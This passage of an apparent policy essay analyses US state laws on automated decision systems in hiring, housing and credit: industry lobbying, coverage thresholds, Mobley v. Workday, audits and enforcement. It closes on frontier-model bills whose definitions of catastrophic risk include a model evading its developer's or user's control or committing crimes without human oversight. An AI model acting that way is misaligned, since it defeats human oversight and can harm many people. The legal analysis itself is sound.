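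Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reported a similar worry that plaintiffs might exploit "alleged ambiguities" in Colorado's first law. The coalition that the California Chamber of Commerce led against AB 1018 also combined the two complaints. CalChamber (2025) wrote that "consequential decisions", "automated decision systems" and other terms needed "additional clarity and/or narrowing". The coalition also wanted to exempt every business with 100 employees or fewer. This would have excluded many clinics but also many landlords, and a family rejected by a landlord's software is no better off when the landlord is small.

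CCIA gave a stronger example in the same letter. Recruiters and staffing agencies use AI to search databases and job boards for candidates. On CCIA's reading, SB 6284 would require them to send a personal notice to everyone the search did not select, including people who never applied and did not know the job existed. That is real over-inclusion, and a legislature could fix it by limiting the notices to applicants. A search tool that never finds women would still do harm, but notifying thousands of people who never applied is a poor way to detect it.

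### Eligibility and denial

On 24 April 2024, BSA (2024) wrote to the Colorado Senate Judiciary Committee about SB 24-205, which then covered decisions about "access to, or the availability, cost, or terms of" the listed goods. Meghan Pensyl, a policy director at BSA, suggested replacing that phrase with "eligibility for and results in the provision or denial of". She argued that eligibility and actual refusal matter most in people's lives, which is probably true of a home or a job.

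Pensyl contrasted such decisions with everyday uses that carry little risk, such as organising digital files, filling in common forms for a person to check, forecasting supply problems and detecting cyberattacks. The existing wording would have covered hardly any of these, since a supply forecast is not a decision about a consumer and filling in a form for later review is not yet a decision. The new wording would therefore have exempted tools other than the harmless ones listed in the letter.

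BSA's wording would have exempted decisions about price. If a lender's software approved two borrowers but charged one of them two percentage points more, that would not have counted as a consequential decision, because both were eligible and both got a loan. The same would hold for a tenant charged a double deposit or a driver charged a higher insurance premium. If race explains the difference, the borrower has suffered discrimination despite getting the loan.

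Colorado's law, enacted in May 2024, refers to "provision or denial" but kept "cost or terms". That December, BSA tried again with *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a marked-up copy of the law that restores BSA's eligibility wording. The markup also limits consequential decisions to those "made by a deployer", which would make it harder to treat the software company as the decision-maker.

### The same argument about chatbots

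Associations have also applied this argument to bills on "AI companions", chatbots that imitate a friend or confidant. TechNet (2026) objected that the definition in Rhode Island's S 2195 would capture tools for research, technical assistance and staff productivity. By TechNet's own account, however, the definition concerned systems that simulate social interaction, remember the user, and converse about personal well-being. A coding assistant does not obviously do these things, but a general-purpose chatbot may, and some people confide in such chatbots. TechNet asked only for specific exclusions. NetChoice (2026) went further on Illinois's SB 316, arguing that an application that learns a user's work preferences "becomes an 'AI companion'" and listing cloud infrastructure among the services at risk. Yet it described the bill as covering systems designed to simulate continuing human-like relationships.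 Remembering preferences does not simulate a relationship, and neither does cloud infrastructure, so by NetChoice's own summary the bill would not cover either example.

### How much the software must contribute

A bill can list every important decision and still cover very little if it applies only when software plays a dominant part in making those decisions. Legislators have tried at least four phrases for this threshold.

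Under Workday's definition, a tool counted as high-risk only if it was "the controlling factor" in a decision, as The Record quoted the phrase, and someone had built, sold or altered it for that purpose. A California Assembly committee analysis quotes the phrase as "a controlling factor", which allows for more than one.

Workday's argument for the phrase, that an informed person may still be responsible for the decision, has some merit. Applicants can complain about that person, and employers have a reason to keep people involved if the duties don't apply when a person really decides. A law that imposes the same duties whether or not a person really decides removes that reason.

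Critics replied that companies would always claim to be in the exempt group. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Record that the clause "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, pointed to the lack of independent audits, which would make a company's claim of exemption much harder to challenge. An employer that claimed exemption would not have to tell workers that it used such a tool.

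In testimony on SB 24-205, given the day Pensyl wrote to the same committee, the Center for Democracy & Technology explained how vendors and employers could escape the law. At that stage Colorado's bill applied to systems that someone had "specifically developed and marketed", or modified, to make a decision or be a "substantial factor" in one. The group argued that vendors nearly always describe their products as aids to human judgement, and that employers always maintain that a person makes the final decision. A vendor could therefore avoid the law with a disclaimer, and an employer could avoid it by having someone approve the software's recommendations without reviewing them. Applicants would then receive no notice and could not contest a claim they had never heard about.

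As evidence, the group cited a study by researchers at Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society, which found that few employers carried out audits or made disclosures under New York City's law on AI in hiring. That law was similarly limited to tools with a dominant effect. Employers may have been opting out, but they may also have been ignoring the law, or few of them may have used such tools. A count of missing audits isn't enough to determine which.

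The testimony asked Colorado to define a substantial factor as any use of AI that could change the outcome. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Judiciary Amendment L.001* (2024) defines it similarly, as a factor that "assists in making, and is capable of altering the outcome of" the decision. The enacted law kept both conditions, which set a low threshold and make the word "substantial" rather misleading. It also dropped the words about marketing, so a system counts according to what it does "when deployed". After these changes, a disclaimer no longer helped the vendor much.

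The law's threshold for high-risk systems was low enough to give the industry a fair complaint. The law counted any AI-generated "content" about a consumer that someone used as a basis for a consequential decision. An employer who reads an AI transcript of an interview before choosing a candidate seems to meet that test, though few people would call the transcript high-risk.

BSA's December mark-up would have raised the threshold considerably by deleting the condition that the factor assists in the decision and replacing "is capable of altering" the outcome with "alters". To prove a case, an applicant would have had to show that the result would have been different without the software. BSA also redefined a high-risk system as one specifically designed, or substantially modified, "with the intended purpose of making" a consequential decision. That brings back the maker's purpose, so a vendor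 whose tool only recommends could say that it was never intended to make decisions.

Under Colorado's replacement law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an AI output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and affect the outcome to "materially influence" a decision. It can do so by ranking, scoring, recommending or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

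Lawyers disagree about whether the new standard sets a higher threshold than the 2024 test. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the change "may even lower" the threshold, while Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, considers it higher. Goodwin's reading fits the labels, because a factor can be more than trivial without being substantial. The definitions better support Ogletree Deakins, because the old law required only that the output could change the result, while the new one requires that it did affect the result. The difference may be small in practice, though, because the new law treats a ranking or score as an example of affecting the outcome. The attorney general may define the phrase further, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and the US Chamber has already asked for a narrower test.

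California's AB 1018 has the lowest threshold of the four. The final text covers software that a deployer uses to profile someone in order to "make or facilitate" a consequential decision. It does not define "facilitate", which in ordinary English includes almost anything that makes a decision easier. The profiling requirement narrows the bill's scope by excluding software that never evaluates the person.

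### Five hundred applicants

Suppose an employer has one vacancy and 500 applicants. An AI tool trained on the records of past employees scores each applicant. The recruiter reads the 25 applications with the highest scores and hires one of those applicants. The employer rejects the other 475 without anyone reading their applications.

| Threshold | The 475 whom nobody read | The 24 whom the recruiter read and rejected |
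|---|---|---|
| "Controlling factor" (Workday's draft) | Depends on how the vendor built and marketed the tool | Probably outside the bill |
| "Substantial factor" (Colorado, 2024) | Covered | Covered if the recruiter used the scores; otherwise arguable |
| "Materially influence" (Colorado, 2026) | Covered | Depends on whether the scores affected the recruiter's choice |
| "Make or facilitate" (California AB 1018) | Covered | Covered, on the ordinary meaning of "facilitate" |

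The score alone decided the outcome for the 475 applicants whose applications the recruiter never read, including the one ranked 26th. This is about as clear a case of a high-risk decision as there can be under either Colorado law or AB 1018. An employer might answer that the only real decision was whom to hire, and that the recruiter made it after reading 25 applications. But Colorado's laws and AB 1018 define the decision either by its effect on an individual or as one about an individual, so each rejection counts separately.

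Under Workday's wording, the same facts give no certain answer. The score controlled 475 rejections, or 95 per cent of the applicants, but coverage also depends on what the tool was developed and marketed to do. If the vendor advertises automatic rejection below a cut-off, the tool falls under the bill. If the vendor's brochure describes a ranking that helps recruiters to prioritise, and the employer alone decided to stop reading at 25, the vendor has a good argument that the tool is not covered. Two employers could treat their applicants identically, yet the bill could cover one employer's tool and not the other's because they bought from different vendors. The opt-out that the Center for Democracy and Technology described would therefore work in this case.

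The 24 finalists are a harder case. Their scores helped them at first by getting their applications read. If the recruiter could not see the scores after that, it is difficult to say that the software affected their rejection. If the scores were printed at the top of each application, they may have swayed the recruiter, who may not know whether they did. Colorado's 2026 test depends on whether the scores had that effect. Under the 2024 test, it was enough that the scores helped with the decision and could have changed it. Workday's reason is strongest for the finalists, because an informed person read their applications and can answer for the choice.

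The reason therefore supports a threshold based on what the person did, which a clause about marketing does not provide. Colorado's 2026 law offers a possible model in its definition of "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence, and not default to the software's output. The law uses this definition only for applicants who ask for a second look after a refusal, but a legislature could also use it at the start and exempt a tool when someone reviewed the application in this way. The 475 would then be covered and the 24 probably would not. Employers would have to keep records showing what the recruiter read, but that is a smaller burden than arguing over how the tool was marketed.

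Small changes to the tool can also change whether a law covers it. If it only counts keywords, it may not be an AI system under the 2024 law, which required that a system "infers" how to generate its output. The 2026 law requires only computation on personal data, so it covers the keyword counter. If the recruiter instead adds up points in a spreadsheet without machine learning, the 2026 law excludes the spreadsheet, provided that the spreadsheet requires human analysis. It is unclear whether cutting off the list after row 25 counts as analysis.

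A recruiter might paste the applications into a general chatbot. The 2026 law leaves out a chatbot whose usage policy forbids such decisions, but only if no "person" intended it to be used for them. The recruiter is a person and did intend that use, so the exclusion may not apply, although the legislators may have been thinking only of the company that sells the chatbot.

### What Colorado's second law covers

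Davis Wright Tremaine describes the scope of SB 26-189 as "significantly narrower" than that of the 2024 law. Much of the text is narrower, and the duties clearly are, since the legislature dropped risk management programmes and impact assessments, but some definitions became wider.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems | Any technology that computes an output about someone from personal data, with listed exclusions |
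| Work | Employment and employment opportunities | The same, but only where an employer–employee relationship exists or may result |
| Housing | Housing in general | Lease or purchase of residential property in Colorado |
| Legal services | Covered | Not covered |
| Price and terms | Covered if the effect is significant | Pay covered; other prices and terms only if likely to limit or effectively deny access |
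| People | Colorado residents | Residents, and others whom a business evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado |

Goodwin notes that the change from AI systems to automated decision-making technology extends the law to software less sophisticated than modern AI. The new law also removes exemptions for banks, credit unions and companies that follow federal agency standards. Consumer Finance Monitor concluded that the law is narrower for most deployers but covers many businesses that the first one did not. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that the list no longer includes legal services. It also no longer includes work that could never lead to an employer–employee relationship, which probably excludes many independent contractors.

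The new treatment of price partly meets BSA's 2024 request. A lender who charges one borrower two percentage points more now makes a consequential decision only if the higher rate is reasonably likely to limit or effectively deny that person's access to credit, so an unfair rate alone may not qualify.

The exclusions also changed. In 2024 the law listed calculators, spreadsheets, anti-fraud tools and similar technologies as outside its scope "unless" they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. The list reassured companies but gave them little extra protection, since a tool had to meet that test to be high-risk in the first place. The law's successor excludes calculators and databases outright. It also excludes "routine scheduling", customer service triage and other low-stakes processes, provided that they do not materially influence access to a covered service.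 This directly addresses the case of Albright's clinic. The calendar is excluded, but a program that pushes some patients to the back of the queue could still be covered, unless the law's separate provisions for health care providers exempt the clinic.

Colorado's new law also excludes advertising, marketing and search from its definition of consequential decisions, with no such proviso. The California Senate committee's analysis of AB 1018 gives a reason for concern. It describes a federal housing discrimination charge against Meta, whose algorithms allegedly relied partly on race, national origin and sex to target housing advertisements. The claims were settled. People cannot apply for a flat if they never see it advertised. Federal housing law applied to Meta and would apply to a similar case, but Colorado's new law would add no protection.

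Under the 2024 law, an anti-fraud tool lost its exclusion if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. SB 26-189 removes activities related to fraud prevention technology, including identity verification, from the definition of a consequential decision. There are good reasons not to explain a fraud detector to fraudsters, but a benefits office that stops someone's payments because software wrongly flagged the claim can argue that it made no consequential decision. The claimant may then have no right under the law to a notice or a human review.

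## Who must prevent harm, and who may enforce

Once a bill covers a hiring tool, legislators must decide who has to check it for bias, what counts as bias, and who may act if the check fails. Trade associations concede more on these questions than their letters about definitions suggest. Bias is the harm they most readily acknowledge in bills on automated decisions, and BSA has published its own framework for reducing it. They object mainly to duties that would let outsiders examine a company's product or sue the company.

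### What the associations accept

In *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*, Pensyl (2026) told an Illinois Senate subcommittee on 9 April that companies should be accountable when AI decides whether someone gets a home, a job or health care. Speaking for BSA, she supported legally requiring both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to run risk management programmes and write impact assessments. A risk management programme consists of the policies, staff and procedures a company uses to find and reduce risks. In an impact assessment, the company identifies possible harms, estimates their potential severity and records what it did about them. She was also open to a duty of care (the ordinary rule that people must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm), especially if the law listed steps that would satisfy it.

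Pensyl opposed outside audits, product liability and strict liability, and she wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer. Companies would have real duties under such a law, but only the attorney general's office could check whether they had met them.

In her January 2025 testimony for SIIA, Abbate accepted fewer duties for developers. She left consumer notices to deployers and resisted the Connecticut bill's requirement that developers document their systems. She recommended relying on industry practice, such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose and limits. She also wanted to limit the attorney general's power to demand data on the basis of that documentation. If a legislature granted both her request and BSA's, the attorney general would be the only enforcer and would have less power to obtain data.

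Not every association wanted a duty of care. Douglas Johnson of the Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics and technology companies, opposed Colorado's SB 24-205 in April 2024, partly because it required "reasonable care". He called the standard vague, since what is reasonable now may not be reasonable once the technology changes. Pensyl praised the duty of care because it can adapt to such changes. Courts already apply it to drivers and doctors, so it is clear enough to use, but a small firm may struggle to know in advance whether it has complied. A list of approved steps helps with that. The Center for Democracy and Technology objected to Colorado's version of such a list because a company that adopted limited safeguards would be presumed to have taken reasonable care.

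A focus on bias also leaves out other harms. The center asked Colorado to extend impact assessments to lost wages, unsafe working conditions, deceptive trade practices and invasions of privacy. A duty to prevent discrimination also will not help people harmed by errors that affect every group equally, such as good candidates of every race and sex who may be rejected because software misreads the dates on all applications.

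### What a developer can know

Associations argue that developers cannot see how customers use their tools, so most duties to the public belong with the deployer. In its 2024 letter to Colorado's Senate Judiciary Committee, BSA gave the example of a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. The software's developer can describe the training data, but the bank knows what the software recommends, what complaints come in and how staff oversee it. In Illinois, Pensyl rejected product liability on the principle that companies should answer only for what they control, which BSA also gave Maryland. Under product liability, a manufacturer can be liable even after taking every reasonable precaution.

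The rule is fair, but it leaves developers with more responsibility than BSA's requests imply. Pensyl's own examples of a duty of care include a company's duty to make its products "safe for ordinary use". The ordinary use of a hiring tool is to rank applicants, so a vendor would bear some responsibility if its tool ranked them unfairly when an employer used it as sold.

BSA's 2024 letter also asked Colorado to delete a requirement that developers tell known customers and the attorney general when they learn that a system has caused discrimination. BSA argued that a developer may have no continuing relationship with its customers, and that one customer's discriminatory use doesn't make every other use discriminatory. For example, one of 40 employers using the same tool might discover that it marks down graduates of women's colleges. The other 39 don't need a warning if that employer added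 the criterion itself, but if the fault came with the tool, all 40 have it and the developer is best placed to warn them. BSA could have asked Colorado to limit the duty to faults in the product. The same letter called for the public to have assurance that companies continuously monitor such systems, which is difficult if developers need not pass on what one customer finds.

Liability divides the two sides more sharply than documentation does. Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback* (2025) describes an August 2025 Colorado proposal that would have required detailed notices and made developers and the companies using their tools jointly liable for discrimination. The industry resisted it. David Edmonson of TechNet welcomed "transparency-focused approaches" as more workable than heavier mandates. Brianna Titone, a Colorado representative who co-sponsored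 the 2024 law, answered that transparency accomplishes little without liability, because a person refused a job or an insurance policy would know more but still "have no recourse".

Colorado's 2026 law divides liability according to fault. If a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 30 per cent at fault, the developer owes $30,000 and the employer owes $70,000. The law allows joint and several liability only where existing law already permits it. In those cases, the applicant could collect the full sum from either company, which matters if one of them is bankrupt. The law also voids contract terms that make one company cover liability for the other's discrimination. Otherwise, a large vendor could make a small employer pay for faults in the vendor's product.

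A developer is liable under this law only if the customer used the tool in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". A vendor may try to protect itself with a disclaimer, as the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in 2024. The word "configured" makes that defense harder than under Workday's draft, because a vendor that sets a tool to reject applicants below a certain score cannot easily deny that it expected rejections.

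### Mobley v. Workday

Chamber of Progress argued in 2024 that civil rights law, rather than a new AI law, should deal with biased software. Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday tests whether civil rights law applies to a developer that didn't employ him or the applicants who later joined the suit.

Early in the case, the federal court in northern California found it plausible that Workday acted as its customers' "agent", because the customers had delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, this finding relied heavily on how automated the tools were and how much authority they had. A vendor whose software only advises a recruiter might therefore not count as an agent. In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action for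 job seekers aged 40 or over, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at that stage.

*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes the most important ruling for developers. On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable. Lin disagreed, citing a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an agent is "directly liable" for its own part in regulated activities. She struck out a separate theory that Workday was liable as an employer for how it screened its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

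The ruling also weakens the claim that developers cannot see how customers use their tools. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, Workday did not dispute that it trained and operated its tools in California, or that the screening and rejection originated there. A company that sells a program for customers to install may know little about how they use it, but one that runs the program itself receives the applications and produces the scores. It may still not know whether a recruiter reads 25 applications or 250, so some duties belong with the employer.

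These rulings did not decide whether Workday's tools discriminate. The lawyer Heather Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (2026) that on a motion to dismiss, the judge asks whether there would be a legal claim if everything in the complaint were true. The latest ruling in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* is from 6 July 2026. In it, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier decision that allowed job applicants to use federal age discrimination law to challenge practices with a disparate impact. More than three years after the case began, the court had still not ruled on the merits.

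So far, existing law appears to cover a developer that screens applicants for its customers, at least in California. This supports Chamber of Progress's argument, but legislators who hear that existing law is enough should also know that Workday, one of the largest vendors, has spent years disputing the reach of the federal age law and California's law.

### Effect and intent

Colorado's 2024 law, as the Colorado General Assembly passed it, defined algorithmic discrimination as a condition in which using an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Texas law of 2025 instead prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class".

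Suppose the 500 applicants in the earlier example are 250 men and 250 women, and the 25 whose applications the recruiter reads are 20 men and five women. The software has passed 8 per cent of the men and 2 per cent of the women. Under an effects test, this gap raises the question of whether the scores measure something the job requires. If they do, the employer may have a defence. Colorado's definition kept this defence available by covering only "unlawful" impacts. Under the Texas law, the gap alone is not enough, and someone would have to show that the company wanted to exclude women.

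Texas's first bill, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, was closer to Colorado's approach and covered a system that "creates an unlawful discrimination" when deployed. On 14 March 2025 its author, Giovanni Capriglione, proposed HB 149, which required intent and specified that disparate impact alone would not prove bias, according to *Texas Two-Step* by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. In *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas*, the firm points out that Texas law already prohibited intentional discrimination, so this part of the act added little. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, complained in *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* that the new bill had dropped the duty of reasonable care.

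The associations differ on intent. Abbate asked to cover only measurable harm, which is compatible with an effects test because a measurable harm can be unintended, but she also wanted some focus on people who use AI to cause harm intentionally. Pensyl did not ask for an intent test, and BSA's framework is explicitly about reducing "unintended bias". An intent test would undercut the impact assessments that BSA supports, because a company doesn't need an assessment to find out what it intended.

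Such a test would miss harm like that alleged in an amended claim in the Workday case. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, has had cancer and asthma. The complaint alleges that hiring software can treat medical leave, or a work history that fits treatment and recovery, as a sign of poor health and reject the applicant for it. A program could learn this pattern from past hiring records without anyone at the vendor or the employer knowing. If the allegation is true, the harm is serious, but Hughes's rejection would probably not violate the Texas law.

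The Center for Democracy and Technology also objected to Colorado's approach in 2024. It feared that a new legal term with its own definition and exceptions would create one standard for discrimination by software and another for discrimination by people. It also argued that a duty to take "reasonable care" was weaker than existing civil rights law, which forbids the discriminatory result itself. Illinois's approach answers both objections. The state amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit the use of AI in employment when it results in illegal discrimination, as Goodwin notes. This places an effects test within ordinary civil rights law, though only for jobs.

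### The company's own assessment or an outsider's

Pensyl opposed third-party audits mainly because the auditing profession hardly exists yet. No professional body certifies AI auditors, and the standards are unfinished, so quality would vary greatly. She added that auditors might need trade secrets, personal data or access to the system itself, each of which creates a risk of leaks.

The first reason is partly valid, but it applies to a company's own assessment too. If nobody has agreed how to measure bias in a hiring tool, the vendor's staff have no better standard than an outsider would. Pensyl answers that companies already know how to write impact assessments from privacy law. But a privacy assessment mostly covers what data a company holds and who might see it, not whether a score treats two groups fairly. The concern about leaks is more practical. Legislators could partly address it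 by requiring confidentiality, as they do for financial auditors, though a security flaw in the audited system would still be a risk.

The Center for Democracy and Technology told Colorado that vendors had already published misleading assessments. Some had assessed themselves, apparently using the most favourable data, and others had hired an outside firm but given it only part of the data. An independent audit based on partial data can therefore mislead as much as a self-assessment, and perhaps more, because readers trust it.

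The center proposed using the definition of an independent auditor in the Lawyers' Committee's model bill. The auditor must not have worked on the system or for the companies involved in the previous five years, must have no significant financial interest in them, and must receive full information about how the system works. These conditions address the abuses the center described, but they would shrink an already small pool of auditors and don't clearly exclude an auditor who hopes for next year's contract.

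A ruling in Mobley's case strengthens the argument for outside review. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because the company's lawyers had curated it and used the results, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). There is a good reason for the privilege, since companies might test less if every bad result went to their opponents. But a company can test its product thoroughly through its lawyers without the people the product scored ever learning the results. An impact assessment that a statute requires may be harder to keep secret, depending on how the legislature writes the duty.

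### The attorney general or the applicant

Most of the laws discussed here leave enforcement to the state. Only the attorney general can enforce HB 149 in Texas, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. Colorado chose the same arrangement for its duties in 2024 and 2026. Pensyl defended exclusive state enforcement as the way to get consistent guidance, because courts hearing private lawsuits could interpret the same duty differently.

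The associations also worry about small firms. Johnson argued that the costs of complying with SB 24-205 would fall hardest on small and medium-sized companies. He didn't mention lawsuits, but their costs are probably even harder on small firms, since a company with ten employees may settle a weak claim it cannot afford to fight. The burden on small firms is a better reason to limit damages or exempt small deployers than to protect every company, including Workday, from private suits.

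The Center for Democracy and Technology called the attorney general and district attorneys "understaffed public officials" and asked Colorado to give consumers and workers a private right of action. Colorado's budget supports the group's concern about staffing. The 2026 law covers lenders, landlords, employers and insurers across the state, but the legislature gave the Department of Law only $46,190 to carry it out in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. The sum may grow, because the law will be in force for only half of that year.

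Weak penalties make the shortage worse. The center asked Colorado to set the maximum fine for skipping an impact assessment above the cost of doing one. A fine just above that cost may still be too low. Suppose an assessment costs $30,000 and the state catches one in ten companies that skip it. A company that thinks only of money will comply only if the fine exceeds $300,000.

Colorado's 2026 law usually gives a company 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. The attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. A cure works well for a missing website notice but less well for an applicant who lost out on a job months before the notice went up, and the law does not explain what the company must do for that person.

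Private lawsuits have problems too. Mobley's has taken more than three years without establishing whether the software discriminates, and in January 2026 Judge Lin told the plaintiffs' lawyers that the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel", Law360 reported. But the lawsuit did not depend on an attorney general choosing to bring it. Colorado's law preserves an applicant's right to sue for discrimination under the state's existing law, but only the attorney general can act if the employer never disclosed that it used the software. Without that disclosure, the applicant may not know there is a case to bring.

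### What Colorado removed and kept

Colorado's two laws show how a legislature can change the mix of these duties. The first law never took effect, so no company had to comply with the duties in its column. HR Dive (2024) and Goodwin describe most of the earlier duties, and the text of SB 26-189 sets out the later ones. The laws also differ in which systems they cover.

| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
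|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk management programme | Deployers | Removed |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, every year and within 90 days of a modification | Removed |
| Reporting discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Public statement about the systems in use | Developers and deployers | Removed |
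| Documentation for deployers | Developers, including information on testing and data governance | Kept in a simpler form, with notice of important updates |
| Notice that software will influence the decision | Deployers | Kept with less detail; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a refusal | Deployers | Kept; due within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Deployers | Kept; does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores |
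| Human review | Deployers, on appeal | Kept "to the extent commercially reasonable", with a definition of meaningful review |
| Division of liability for discrimination by fault | None | Added |
| Ban on passing that liability to the other company by contract | None | Added |

The law removed risk programmes, impact assessments and a duty of care, all of which Pensyl had told Illinois a month earlier that she could accept. Companies in Colorado therefore have fewer duties to look for bias before they use a tool than BSA said it would support, while applicants keep most of their rights to challenge a refusal afterwards. Those rights help an applicant whose record contains a wrong date, but they are less useful against bias, because a rejected woman cannot tell from her own case whether the software passed men four times as often.

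Goodwin expects many companies to test their systems anyway, because they may have to defend a discrimination claim, can no longer transfer the liability by contract, and could use evidence of testing to help show that they took care. This is plausible for large vendors, particularly after the Workday rulings. A landlord who thinks a lawsuit unlikely has less incentive to test, and any company can keep its results private by having its lawyers run the tests, as Workday did.

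California's privacy regulations take effect on the same day. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), they let people opt out of automated decisions unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer, but they place no documentation duties on developers. Colorado offers no opt-out. If a rejected person asks, its deployers must name the software's developer and describe the personal data used, but only as far as the developer has given them the information. A developer may withhold trade secrets but must tell the deployer that it has done so.

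If all 475 applicants whose applications the recruiter never read ask for human review, the employer may argue that reading them all is not commercially reasonable. The explanation can arrive up to 30 days after the rejection, by which time someone else may have the job. The attorney general must adopt rules on review by 1 January 2027 and could specify when an employer may refuse a review.

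## Catastrophic risk in frontier model bills

Unlike bills on hiring tools, frontier model bills address catastrophes that have not happened, so legislators have to decide in advance how large a harm must be to count, which companies must guard against it and what those companies must do. Trade associations disputed these choices in California, New York and Illinois, and the resulting laws require much less of companies than the first bill would have.

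### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) calls it the first bill in any state or in Congress to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) used the term "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as "other grave harms" of similar severity. The bill did not say how many casualties were "mass".

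The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, set the threshold for catastrophic harm at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through one of the same types of weapon or through a model that committed a crime with "no meaningful human intervention". AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the bill.

California tried again with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The bill defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a listed weapon, evading the control of its developer or user,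 or carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight. New York put the same definition into its amended RAISE Act in March 2026 (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Illinois also used it in SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

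| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | SB 53 (September 2025) | RAISE as amended (March 2026) | Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", undefined | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | $500 million or more | $1 billion or more | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
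| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
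| Ban on release at "unreasonable" risk | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty, first and later violations | 10 and 30 per cent of the cost of training | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million each | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million and $3 million |

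The damage threshold doubled after SB 1047, which favoured the companies, but the casualty threshold fell. Phillips-Robins and Singer described SB 53's July 2025 draft as using a threshold of 100 deaths, as New York's bill did, while the enacted law uses 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 also has a separate category for evasion of control, which does not require the model to commit a crime.

The definition narrowed more in which causes of harm it covers. SB 1047 covered a model that gave someone "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Under the laws enacted since, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used a model to plan an attack on a regional power grid, directed every step itself and did $3 billion of damage, that would have been a critical harm under SB 1047. It would not be a catastrophic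 risk under the later laws, because people directed the attack.

The "single incident" requirement also narrows the definition. SB 1047 counted the damage from a "series of cyberattacks" together. If a model attacks ten hospitals and does $150 million of damage to each, the total is $1.5 billion, but a company could argue that these were ten incidents and that none reached the threshold. The later laws do not define "incident".

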